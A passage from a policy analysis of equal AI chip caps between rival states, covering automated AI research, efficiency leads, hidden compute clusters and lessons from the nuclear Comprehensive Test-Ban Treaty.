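Training a model takes far more chips than running it. Barnett notes that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train, but that a cluster of only a few can run the result. Once training ends, the same chips can run thousands of copies. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, write the number of copies as:

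number of copies = A × K / c

K is the compute a developer sets aside for running models, c is the compute one copy needs at a reference level of efficiency, and A is efficiency relative to that level. If A doubles, the same chips run twice as many copies.

Suppose each state in the earlier worked example uses 20,000 of its 100,000 chips to run AI researchers.

| Quantity | Assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
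| Chip speed | A tenth of the useful speed in training, because generating text is less efficient | 4 × 10^13 operations a second |
| Cost of a token | 370 billion parameters per token (ten times DeepSeek-V3), two operations each | 7.4 × 10^11 operations |
| Running copies | Each writes 50 tokens a second | About 22,000 |
| Working time | 24 hours a day, counted in 8-hour workdays | About 65,000 agent-workdays a day |
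| Researcher equivalents | An agent-workday is worth a third of a human workday | About 22,000 |

The last assumption combines two sources. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. In a survey by METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, technical workers said that AI tools had raised the value of their work by a median of 1.4 to 2 times. If 3.1 agent-workdays double the value of one human workday, each adds about a third of a human workday. The survey did not measure OpenAI's researchers, so this estimate is only a rough guide.

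OpenAI's own computing use suggests a much lower total. Its median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. If that bought 3.1 agent-workdays, each cost about $190. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour per chip, one copy would occupy about 12 chips, and 20,000 chips would supply about 1,700 researcher equivalents. That number is too low because customer prices include a profit margin. But some researchers use over $7,000 a day, so the average agent-workday may cost more than $190, which would make the number too high.

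Even the lower figure would amount to a large research organisation, and the higher one is comparable to the tens of thousands of people Scher considers capable of frontier research. A state whose model needed a third as much compute to run would have three times as many AI researchers on the same chips.

The number of copies that capped chips can run would also grow during an agreement, even if inspectors enforced the cap perfectly. Tadepalli uses an estimate that, after allowing for better hardware, the compute needed to run a model at a fixed level of performance falls 3.2-fold a year (90% interval 1.5 to 6.8). At that rate, 20,000 chips would run about ten times as many equally capable copies after two years.

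### Whether extra labour can replace experiments

AI researchers also need chips to test their ideas, so the value of extra copies of them depends on the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers, which measures how easily one can replace the other. If compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to wages and companies respond by using 2% more compute per researcher, the elasticity is 2. Above 1, the inputs are substitutes, as when a kitchen without a food processor can manage with another cook. Below 1, they are complements, as when an airline short of aircraft gains little from more pilots.

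Whitfill and Wu combine compute and labour as follows:

research effort = (γ × compute^r + (1 − γ) × labour^r)^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1) / σ

Here σ is the elasticity and γ is the weight on compute. The table shows how much research effort rises if a state multiplies its research labour while experimental compute stays fixed, assuming equal weights.

| Elasticity | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour |
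|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 4.6× | 35× |
| 1 | 3.2× | 10× |
| 0.5 | 1.8× | 2.0× |
| 0 | 1× | 1× |

The first and last rows correspond to Whitfill and Wu's two results from the same companies. They collected 27 observations, one per company per year, on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over the period, and companies used far more of it per employee. The simple model therefore gives an elasticity of 2.58, which makes compute and labour strong substitutes.

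Their second model measures compute by the number of near-frontier experiments it can run. Frontier models grew so quickly that the cost of such an experiment rose faster than wages, even as each operation became cheaper. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on compute, which suggests that they could not easily replace it with people. The estimated elasticity of substitution between the two is −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would make experiments and labour perfect complements.

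If the first result is right, a chip cap only weakly limits research, because a state with a better model could run a larger AI workforce on its chips, find methods faster and widen its efficiency lead. If the second is right, thousands of extra AI researchers would mostly wait for experiments, and equal chips would keep the two states' research speeds closer together.

Even then, states could differ in how much they learn from small tests. If a state used half of its 100,000 chips for experiments for a year, it could run about 630 experiments of 10^24 FLOP but could not complete one of 10^27. A state that could predict the outcome of a large run from tests at 10^24 FLOP could run ten times as many useful experiments as a rival that had to test at 10^25. Better AI researchers might help with such predictions.

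The data are too weak to choose between the two models. Whitfill and Wu had one report of how OpenAI divided its compute in 2024, which put research compute at a third of training compute, and they applied that ratio to every company and year. They acknowledge that this could make the second estimate badly wrong, because it assumes that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites a very different estimate for the same company and year, in which 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. The headcounts also include staff who do no research.

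### When progress would sustain itself

Better models can help researchers find better methods, which lead to still better models. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* calls the result a self-sustaining acceleration if progress keeps speeding up with no growth in chips or human researchers. That is close to the situation under a chip cap. In its simplest form, the condition is:

return to research × rise in research effort per ECI point × rise in ECI from better efficiency > 1

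The first term is the ratio of efficiency growth to growth in research effort, which the paper puts at about 1. The third term is 6.5, because the Epoch Capabilities Index rises by about 6.5 points when efficiency grows 2.7-fold (the base of natural logarithms). The middle term must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching from the older model to the newer one had made its research about 15% more productive.

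The paper's estimate of the actual gain is 9% per point. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold gain in productivity, which works out to 9% per point, compounded. Reaching the threshold over the same period would have required a roughly tenfold gain.

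The fourfold figure is probably too high, since it comes from employees' own estimates and a faster engineer does not speed up every part of research. But 9% is an average over a period when models became much more useful, so the latest gains may be larger. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* says the figure is probably rising and does not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon.

The threshold depends on how fast efficiency improves, which is disputed. Epoch AI's best guess is tenfold a year. At that rate, if research effort triples over the same period, the first term becomes 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, so the estimated 9% would be enough. Negotiators therefore could not tell whether the leader's progress would speed up or slow down under a cap.

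A METR experiment described in the paper gives one reason to expect a slowdown. AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. Human contributors to this task cost about $2,500 for each 1% improvement. The agents found the first improvements cheaply, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. If this is typical, a state could not keep raising its research output just by giving more chips to the same model.

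### More copies and more capable copies

Tadepalli rejects the Jones equation's assumption that researchers are interchangeable, pointing out that no number of first-year computer science students would do better research than the person who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli instead divides AI research into tasks and separates improvements in capability, the share of tasks that AI can do at all, from improvements in efficiency, the amount of work a unit of compute does on those tasks.

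The next table applies Tadepalli's equation to a state with 5,000 human researchers, an invented number. It shows the state's total research effort relative to those humans working alone, using Tadepalli's main value of 0.61 for the elasticity between tasks.

| Share of tasks AI can do | 22,000 AI researcher equivalents | 44,000 AI researcher equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.7× | 1.7× |
| 50% | 3.5× | 4.2× |
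| 90% | 5.4× | 9.8× |

Doubling the number of copies of a model nearly doubles research if the model can do nine-tenths of the tasks, but adds almost nothing if it can do only a fifth, because humans still have to do the rest. A state with a much more capable model could therefore have three times the research effort of a state with equal chips and an equal human workforce, even if both models took the same compute to run.

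Progress on fixed chips can accelerate indefinitely only if capability and efficiency both improve fast enough to outpace the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Tadepalli measures each by a ratio that must exceed 1. The central estimate is 3.45 for capability (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (95% interval 0.45 to 2.52). Both ratios exceeded 1 in 49% of simulations that drew the uncertain inputs at random. Tadepalli cautions that the 49% figure is not the probability of an acceleration, because it depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs.

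The efficiency ratio was the lower of the two in 80% of the simulations. Efficiency matters under a chip cap because it is the only way to get more AI researchers from a fixed number of chips. Tadepalli calculates that, at the central estimates, lowering the efficiency ratio by about 6% would prevent a self-sustaining acceleration. Research restrictions might therefore do more by slowing reductions in the compute needed to run models than by slowing gains in capability.

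The model leaves out experimental compute. If Whitfill and Wu's second result is right, a shortage of experiments could stop an acceleration that Tadepalli's equations allow. The model also assumes that humans always keep some tasks, so it cannot describe a state that has fully automated research.

### How much research AI does inside laboratories

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides the work of building a frontier model into engineering and research. AI's contribution to engineering is easier to see. Anthropic engineers each added about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. METR (2026) converted this increase into a gain in total productivity. If engineers used to spend half their time on code, their productivity rose by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8. If AI mainly speeds up less important code, the factor is 2.3 to 2.7. Both estimates would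 be too high if AI writes longer programs than people do.

OpenAI analysed its own researchers' use of coding agents and found that the agents' total working time was below the humans' until June 2026. The company says it has reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But people had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. High-level planning made up a tiny share of what the agents wrote, and people still chose the research priorities.

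AI systems' research judgement also seems to be improving. Anthropic compared its models' research decisions with those of its staff, according to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. Claude Mythos Preview made the better decision 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025.

These measures count activity or success on separate tasks, and all could rise without much effect on the next model. The most direct evidence on overall progress is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data on model performance, training compute and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees.

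METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, based on comparing scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI since October 2025 with the trend from March 2024. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the increase at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR tentatively estimated that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration.

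The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when METR includes models from other developers. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the conclusion, and a hostile government would have even less evidence.

However, IFP, an American think tank, reported that as of August 2026, Epoch AI's benchmarks showed no recent acceleration. An index of public models might miss a speedup at one company, or Anthropic's internal tests might exaggerate it.

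Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which requires progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much. Anthropic said only that it might reach the threshold imminently. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that models from July had crossed a separate, early warning threshold. Researchers still do much of the work. According to Globaia, METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training entirely by itself.

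A twofold difference in speed would still matter a lot under an agreement. Suppose two states start with equally good methods, and one improves its efficiency threefold in a year. If automated research lets the other progress twice as fast, its efficiency rises ninefold, and it ends the year with a 3× lead. In the worked example, the follower's margin after detection would shrink from 229 days to 36. The real difference might be smaller, because Anthropic's experimental compute was probably growing while METR measured its progress, and a cap would prevent such growth.

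### Competition for the same chips

A state under a cap must divide its chips among running AI systems as researchers, testing their ideas and training the final system. If the follower in the worked example kept 20,000 chips for AI researchers throughout its training run, the run would take 361 days instead of 289.

A state might finish sooner if it used all its chips for research before starting to train. If the follower delayed training by 60 days, its methods would have to improve by at least 26% in that time to make up for the delay. At a threefold yearly gain, they would improve by only 20%. If automated research doubled the pace, they would improve by 43%. Training would then take 201 days, and the whole breakout would take 321 days instead of 349. A state with a 10× lead would not benefit from such a delay, because its training run takes only 29 days. Automated research during a breakout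 therefore helps most when the final run is long, either because the state is less efficient, the cap is low or the forbidden system needs a lot of compute.

Developers can also move chips between uses quickly. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons. Over the following week, the chips allocated to Astra-class models in one group of training workloads fell by 59%, but increased use by other models offset about 85% of the decrease. Developers under a training threshold could similarly shift chips from large training runs to AI researchers and small experiments. A limit that covers only training might therefore speed up the search for better methods.

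Human talent could become less important as AI systems do more of the research. A country with few experienced researchers could run thousands of copies of a capable model, and an open-weight model would give every country with enough chips the same assistants. A country short of talent would still be at a disadvantage in tasks that AI could not do, so a few people with excellent judgement might become more valuable even as large workforces became less so. A state with a much better secret model would have an advantage that no survey of researchers would reveal.

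### Hidden clusters without hidden teams

Barnett argues that restrictions on human researchers would be far less effective once AI systems could automate research. Inspectors could interview every known specialist and still miss a project in which AI did most of the research, because such a project would not need a large team.

The size of the hidden cluster would still matter. By the two estimates above, the 16 chips that Scher and colleagues would leave unmonitored could supply about 17 researcher equivalents or one. A hidden site with 7,900 chips, which satellites might miss, could supply about 8,500 or 650. Even 650 is more than four times the 148 people whom DeepSeek credited with research and engineering on V3. But the site would need some of its chips to test the methods that its AI researchers proposed.

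With the models of late 2026, such a project would still need people to choose its direction and correct its mistakes. It would also need technicians to run the chips, though they would need no expertise in AI research. As models take over more of the research, inspectors would have to rely more on finding the chips and, at declared sites, on checking what the chips are running.

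## The nuclear test ban and the knowledge that tested states kept

States have already accepted an equal limit despite very unequal knowledge. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 forbids every party to set off a nuclear explosion. When it opened for signature, the United States had conducted more than 1,000 nuclear tests, while most countries had conducted none. States that had tested weapons kept what they had learned, much as a state with more efficient training methods would keep them under an equal chip cap.

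### The same ban for unequal states

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) bars its parties from carrying out "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion", or helping anyone else to do so (NPT Briefing Book, *Nuclear Weapon Testing Treaties*, 2026). It does not define a nuclear explosion. According to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026), the five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers all take the term to mean any test that produces a self-sustaining chain reaction.

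The totals below come from the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally*.

| State | Tests | First and last test | Position on the treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,030 | 1945, 1992 | Signed, never ratified |
| Soviet Union | 715 | 1949, 1990 | Russia ratified in 2000 and withdrew its ratification in 2023 |
| France | 210 | 1960, 1996 | Ratified |
| United Kingdom | 45 | 1952, 1991 | Ratified |
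| China | 45 | 1964, 1996 | Signed, never ratified |
| North Korea | 6 | 2006, 2017 | Not signed |
| India | 3 | 1974, 1998 | Not signed |
| Pakistan | 2 | 1998 | Not signed |

The US Department of Energy's total of 1,054 American tests includes 24 joint tests with Britain. By September 1996, India had tested only once, and Pakistan and North Korea had never tested.

The treaty is still not in force because nine of the 44 named states that must ratify it have not done so, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026). Support is otherwise broad, with 188 signatories after Tonga signed and ratified in July 2026, according to *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* in the Dutch government's treaty database. Only North Korea has openly tested a nuclear weapon since 1998.

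An international network of sensors already monitors for explosions, but short-notice inspections of suspicious sites cannot begin until the treaty enters into force. Even then, a party could withdraw with six months' notice if "extraordinary events" threatened its "supreme interests", according to the Peace and Health Blog's *30 years later* (2026).

### What a tested state keeps

A state that stops testing keeps its measurements from past explosions, the computer programs it checked against them, and designers who remember what went wrong. It can also continue experimenting. The National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012), a study for the US government, lists activities that the State Department considers permitted, including computer modelling, research on nuclear materials, laser fusion and subcritical experiments.

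In a subcritical experiment, scientists use explosives to shock plutonium in an arrangement that cannot sustain a chain reaction. They learn how the metal behaves under extreme pressure without causing a nuclear explosion. In laser fusion, lasers compress a small capsule of hydrogen fuel until some of it fuses. This creates conditions that otherwise occur only in stars and nuclear weapons.

Any party may do this work, but it is more useful to a state with a long test record. The National Research Council concludes that under a ban a state can deploy a weapon with confidence only if its design falls within the range the state has already tested. That range is wide for a state that has run hundreds of varied tests, while a state that has run none has to rely on simple designs.

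France prepared for this limit. Its 2008 defence white paper said that without testing, France could not guarantee identical replacements for ageing warheads. The replacements would instead use a "robust" design that France had validated in its last series of tests, shortly before it signed the treaty.

### Stockpile Stewardship

Stockpile Stewardship, the American programme for keeping nuclear weapons working without explosive tests, began in the 1990s, after the last American test in September 1992. Each year engineers take apart a sample of warheads and look for corrosion, cracks and other signs of age. If they find a defect, scientists use simulations and permitted experiments to judge whether it matters and whether a repair would work. The directors of the weapons laboratories report every year on whether the country needs to test again.

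Much of this depends on the simulations, which scientists check against old tests. They simulate a device that the United States once exploded and compare the results with measurements from the time, such as the energy released. A good match may mean little if earlier designers adjusted factors in the program until it reproduced that explosion. A more demanding check is to predict a test that nobody used for the adjustments. If the program predicts many different tests correctly, scientists have more reason to trust it on something that was never tested, such as the effect of 50-year-old plutonium.

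The laboratories express their confidence in a weapon roughly as follows:

confidence ratio = margin / uncertainty

The margin is the distance between a component's expected performance and the point at which the weapon would fail. The uncertainty is how far off the expected performance might be. Suppose, using invented numbers, that two states have the same design with a margin of 10 units. If the state with many tests has an uncertainty of 4, its ratio of margin to uncertainty is 2.5. If the state with few tests has an uncertainty of 12, its ratio is 0.8, and it cannot rely on the weapon. This could happen even if the two states had identical computers.

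The programme has gone well so far. By 2012, the National Research Council judged that the United States was better able to maintain its weapons without testing than experts had expected ten years earlier. But the programme needs people as well as records. The panel of a 2002 study, which included three former laboratory directors, considered it imperative to keep high-quality scientists, according to the Arms Control Association's *Technical Issues Related to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban*. A designer who was 30 at the time of the last American test is now 64, so the United States will soon have few working designers who took part in one.

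### India's objection

India argued in 1996 that the draft test ban treaty would leave the nuclear powers free to improve their weapons. Arundhati Ghose, its negotiator, called the draft a ban on test explosions rather than a comprehensive test ban. According to Outlook India's *The scope of CTBT*, India wanted to delete the word "explosion" so that the treaty would also cover laboratory tests and computer simulation. India also wanted the nuclear powers to commit to disarmament by a fixed date, but all five repeatedly refused.

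Other governments mostly answered that no better treaty was available. According to the UN release republished by ScienceBlog (1996), the chairman of the negotiations said they had reached the limit of what they could achieve, and that many countries would accept the text despite remaining concerns. The American delegation told the Conference on Disarmament, where the talks took place, that President Clinton would support the chairman's draft without change. India blocked the consensus the Conference required, so supporters took the treaty to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by a large majority. Ghose complained afterwards that the nuclear powers did not want to discuss disarmament, according to the United Nations' *Press Conference Sponsored by India* (1996).

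Kimball (2025) argues in *The CTBT, the Global Nuclear Test Moratorium, and New U.S. Threats* that the norm against testing hinders new and more advanced warhead designs, which would mean the ban limits the nuclear powers even though they keep their laboratories. India's wider ban would also have been very hard to verify, because a weapons simulation looks like any other program running on a large computer. Seismometers, by contrast, can pick up an underground explosion from thousands of kilometres away.

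Later experience partly supports both sides. The National Research Council found that Russia and China had modernised their arsenals during the moratorium, as India had predicted. Many of the improvements were to missiles and submarines, which the treaty does not cover. The Council expected changes to warheads to stay within the range of past tests. The treaty therefore preserved the tested states' advantage but limited how far they could extend it.

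India then gained some of the missing experience by testing again in May 1998. Its government said the results would help its scientists simulate weapons by computer and, if necessary, carry out subcritical experiments. Pakistan tested later the same month.

### What cheating would gain each state

A violator would probably choose small explosions, which are harder to detect. The National Academy of Sciences' *Technical Issues Related to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2002) concluded that, with a complete monitoring network, no state could be confident of hiding a test above one or two kilotons. The Hiroshima bomb released about 13 kilotons. The next table combines the judgements of the 2002 and 2012 studies.

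| Activity | State with little test experience | State with long test experience |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted work only | Simple, heavy weapons | Upkeep of existing weapons, and changes within the range of past tests |
| Small hidden tests | Limited improvements to simple weapons | Safety checks, some small weapons and partial development of new components |
| Open tests at full scale | Advanced weapons, eventually | New kinds of advanced weapon |

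A state with testing experience knows more about concealing a test, and it learns more from a small one because it can compare the result with its records. The 2002 study concluded that less experienced states would probably have much more trouble hiding a significant test, and that hidden tests would not let them master weapons more advanced than those they could build without testing.

However, the states most able to cheat had the least to gain from it. Russia and China could learn something useful from small hidden tests, but according to the study, this would add little to the threat they already posed to the United States. Russia might gain more than other states from the smallest tests, because Soviet scientists had carried out about 90 of them as a regular part of weapons development. The National Research Council could not identify a significant advantage that any state would gain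 from tests releasing less energy than a ton of explosive.

Repeated testing also makes cheating riskier. If a state has a 90% chance of hiding one test and the risks are independent, it has an 81% chance of hiding two, a 73% chance of hiding three, and a less than 50% chance of hiding seven. States have usually needed several tests to trust a new weapon, though one might be enough to answer a specific question about an old design.

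According to the 2002 study, if every country were free to test nuclear weapons, other countries would probably make more relative progress than the United States, which had already done so many tests. Losey (2025), in *Experts*, reports that experts made the same point when American testing came up again in 2025.

### Why China signed

China therefore accepted a ban that stopped it from catching up by testing. The United States partly wanted this. Ghose recalled in NIAS's *India and the CTBT negotiations* that John Holum, head of the US arms control agency, had told her the Americans were focused on constraining Russia and China. China nevertheless became the second country to sign, after the United States.

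China carried out its last nuclear test on 29 July 1996, less than two months before signing the test ban. The National Academy of Sciences thought China had probably tested a warhead suitable for its new mobile missiles by then. If so, China already had the design it most needed when it signed.

China's strategy also required less than America's. The study describes it as deterring an attack by threatening a small fraction of the American population. A heavier or less efficient warhead would serve this purpose almost as well as the best American one. China could also build many more weapons of the types it had already tested, and it later did. By November 2026 it had more than 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia each had more than 5,000, according to AP's *Trump, Xi, Putin hold first-ever three-way talks* (2026).

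Diplomacy probably also influenced China's decision. At a conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1995, China and the other members had agreed to complete a test ban by 1996, so refusing would have been embarrassing. A ban might also have stopped India, a neighbour and rival, from developing tested weapons. China never ratified the treaty, so its legal commitment was weaker than a full party's. These motives are inferences from China's situation, and it is unclear how much weight its leaders gave each.

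The American advantage was also smaller than the number of tests suggests. The United States had carried out 23 times as many tests as China, but China tested its first thermonuclear weapon less than three years after its first atomic bomb, while the United States had taken more than seven. A follower that knows a weapon is possible can skip many experiments, and a state usually learns less from its thousandth test than from its tenth.

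### The ban since October 2025

In October 2025, shortly before meeting Xi Jinping in South Korea, Donald Trump announced that he had ordered the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. The order was unclear because the Department of Energy, not the Department of War, tests nuclear weapons (Lewis and Stein 2025, *A Return to Nuclear Testing*). Some people expected explosions, while others thought the order concerned missiles. Energy Secretary Chris Wright said the planned tests were "not nuclear explosions" (GZERO Media, *Bombs away*).

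The order seems to refer to a 2021 State Department report, which concluded that Russia, and possibly China, had carried out very small nuclear tests. The Foreign Service Journal (2026) reports that a State Department official accused China more directly in February 2026. The alleged explosion took place in June 2020 at Lop Nur, China's old test site. Data from the treaty's monitoring network and other seismic stations are inconclusive, and nobody has independently confirmed the accusations against either country.

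Even if the accusations are true, it is doubtful that the United States needs to respond in kind. Jill Hruby, who used to run the agency in charge of American warheads, said that very small tests would provide extra information but that Stockpile Stewardship does not need them.

The two governments have since discussed ways to settle such disputes. In September 2026, the Trump administration was holding quiet talks with China about China's growing arsenal and compliance with the ban, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Officials Press China On Suspected Nuclear Tests* (2026). *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits amid concerns* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026) reports that by October, Washington was pushing for each country to visit the other's nuclear sites. NNSA (2026), the agency Hruby once led, also set off conventional explosives underground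 in Nevada to improve its ability to detect small nuclear tests.

As of 9 October, the United States had not resumed explosive nuclear testing. When the American, Chinese and Russian presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November, they promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their statement, *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (Xinhua, 2026), does not mention testing.

### How far the comparison extends to AI

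A chip cap resembles a limit on warheads more than a test ban, because it limits quantity. The Stimson Center's *Never a More Important Time to Halt a Nuclear Arms Race* distinguishes agreements that limit the quantity of weapons, such as the New START treaty between the United States and Russia, from limits on testing, which affect their quality. The nearest AI equivalent of a test ban would be a training threshold, because it would forbid experiments at full scale.

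A limit on the size of training runs could preserve a similar advantage. Suppose an agreement banned runs above 10^24 FLOP after one state's developers had completed many runs of 10^26 FLOP and another's had completed none. The first state would still have the records of its large runs. It could learn which small experiments to trust by using them to predict the results of those runs, as weapons scientists do with old tests. The second state could not do this without breaking the agreement.

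Newcomers to AI would still have many more opportunities to learn than new nuclear states have under the test ban. A nuclear state needs explosions to develop advanced weapons with confidence, whereas about half the training innovations in Barnett's catalogue needed no more than eight H100s. A newcomer with 100,000 permitted chips could run such experiments every day. Its main difficulty would be confirming that the results held at full scale.

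The same freedom could help the leader pull further ahead. Weapons scientists can run any simulation, but they have little reason to trust a design far outside the range of past tests. AI developers, by contrast, can try a new training method on permitted models and see at once whether it works at that size. India's complaint that laboratory work would continue might therefore be more serious for an AI agreement than it was for the test ban in 1996.

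Nuclear knowledge has also spread more slowly. China's first nuclear test came 19 years after America's, while Chinese AI developers have matched American models after seven months on average. This contrast overstates the difference in how fast knowledge spreads, because a new nuclear state also has to produce plutonium or enriched uranium, which can take years even when its scientists know what to do. Still, unlike AI companies, weapons laboratories do not publish their designs or sell access to their products. A lagging AI developer is therefore likely to gain the knowledge it lacks sooner than an untested nuclear state, unless an agreement makes AI research equally secret.

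The biggest difference may be how much a lead is worth. China could deter the United States with warheads less refined than American ones, so it could live with a permanent disadvantage in testing. A country behind in AI might have no such fallback if the first to build a forbidden system gained a decisive advantage. China's signature in 1996 is therefore weak evidence that it would accept an efficiency gap under an equal chip cap. But an equal cap would require the United States to give up its advantage in hardware, a benefit to China that the test ban did not offer.

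## Whether equal caps lock in the leader's advantage

China accepted a test ban that left it permanently behind in nuclear testing. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib (2026) argue that it would reject an agreement to slow the development of the most advanced AI models ("pacing") if the agreement kept it permanently behind. They therefore want Washington to be ready to threaten to throttle China's AI progress, so that the US has something to trade for a deal.

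Unlike a pacing deal, an equal chip cap would also end the United States' lead in number of chips. Whether China would still remain permanently second depends on how long an efficiency lead lasts once both states have the same hardware.

### Why the lead might last

Without a cap, a state with worse methods can make up for them with more hardware. An equal cap prevents this, so a state that is behind has to improve its methods, data or researchers instead.

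Equal caps would greatly change how developers make progress. Mertens and colleagues calculate that extra compute alone could account for all of the improvement in the best models they studied. They expect that if compute stops growing quickly, progress will slow and depend more on better methods. Under a cap, the follower would therefore have to compete on methods, where the leader is ahead.

The leader might also keep improving faster. With a better model, it can run better AI researchers on the same number of chips, which matters most if research labour can replace experiments. And if governments respond to the cap by classifying research, the follower will have less to copy.

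Gan's model suggests why a state that expected to remain second would be a poor partner. In the model, an agreement preserves each state's expected share of strategic control, and it lasts only while the benefits of cooperation outweigh the burden of deterring a secret breakout. The agreement can last almost 19 months if the two states expect equal shares, about 11 months if the leader expects 55%, and only three months if the leader expects 60%. As the leader's share grows, the follower gains less from cooperating and is more tempted to break out. The payoffs are invented, so the exact durations mean little, but the pattern supports Goldstein and Salib's argument.

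### The American advantage in chips

The main reply is that the United States also leads in chips, probably by more than it leads in methods. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, projected that the United States would have 14.3 million AI accelerators (chips built for AI) at the end of 2025, against 4.6 million in China, or 4.8 million according to a breakdown in the same analysis. Neither figure for China includes smuggled chips or those that Chinese companies rent abroad, but the count also treats all accelerators as equal, although American ones are faster on average.

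Estimates of total computing power show a wider gap. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) puts the American advantage at about nine to one and considers it more important than a few months' lead in research. Anthropic cites a study projecting an advantage of about eleven to one if the United States tightens its export controls.

The gap in new production is wider still. In testimony in June 2026, David Feith of the Hudson Institute cited an IFP forecast of that year's production, equivalent to 6.89 million Nvidia B300 chips for the United States and between 62,000 and 160,000 for Huawei, a ratio of at least 43 to one. This ratio exaggerates the difference in what the two countries can use, because it covers only one year's production and leaves out the American chips that Chinese companies buy or rent.

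With nine times China's computing power and three times its efficiency, the United States could in principle train a given model 27 times as fast. An equal cap would reduce that to three times, removing two-thirds of the American advantage on a logarithmic scale. If the chip ratio were only three to one, as in the CSIS count, the cap would remove about half.

The cap has to be low to do this. A cap of ten million accelerators per state would require the United States to give up 4.3 million, but China would still have less than half that many unless it could buy or make millions more. Under the worked example's cap of 100,000 per state, the United States would give up more than 99% of its accelerators and China about 98%.

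CSIS also gives a reason to think that equal chips would help China less than the national totals imply. It argues that China needs only enough chips for one laboratory to match the best American laboratories, and that it can probably already build clusters of 100,000 chips. If so, an equal cap would not help China with a single training run of that size.

America's surplus chips are still useful for other work. Parrack points out that they can run more AI researchers, experiments and AI workers in the economy and the armed forces, and that these uses become more valuable as AI improves. Parrack also considers the objection that China might pool its compute while American companies could not. If five American companies held equal shares of a ninefold advantage, each would have only 1.8 times as much compute as a single Chinese project.

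A tight cap would also reduce the benefits of the leader's methods if those benefits grow with scale, as Gundlach and colleagues found for the Transformer. Barnett judges that rival states' existing hardware is probably sufficient for current kinds of algorithmic innovation, so the follower could probably continue its own research. The leader could too, so this research would narrow the gap only if the follower is at least as good at it or can copy the leader's results.

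### A simple model of catching up

Suppose the follower closes a share s of the logarithmic gap each year by copying. Closing half of this gap turns a 9× lead into a 3× lead, and closing all of it makes the states equal. Each state's own research also raises its efficiency by a fixed factor every year. The lead then changes as follows:

lead next year = (leader's yearly gain / follower's yearly gain) × (lead this year)^(1 − s)

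If s is above zero, the lead eventually settles at:

eventual lead = (leader's yearly gain / follower's yearly gain)^(1/s)

The next table assumes that the leader's own research brings a 3× gain each year, the follower's brings a 2× gain, and the lead starts at 3×. The last column uses the eventual lead in the earlier worked example to calculate the follower's margin after it detects a breakout by the leader.

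| Share of the gap copied each year | Lead after one year | Lead after five years | Eventual lead | Follower's margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5× | 1.5× | 1.5× | 133 days |
| 0.5 | 2.6× | 2.3× | 2.25× | 69 days |
| 0.25 | 3.4× | 4.5× | 5.1× | none |
| 0 | 4.5× | 23× | grows by half each year | none |

If the follower copies quickly, the lead soon falls to what the leader has discovered in the past year. Slow copying lets the lead grow, but it eventually levels off because a wider gap leaves the follower more to copy. Gan derives the same kind of limit for a gap in capability. That limit equals the difference between the two states' own research speeds, divided by the rate of diffusion.

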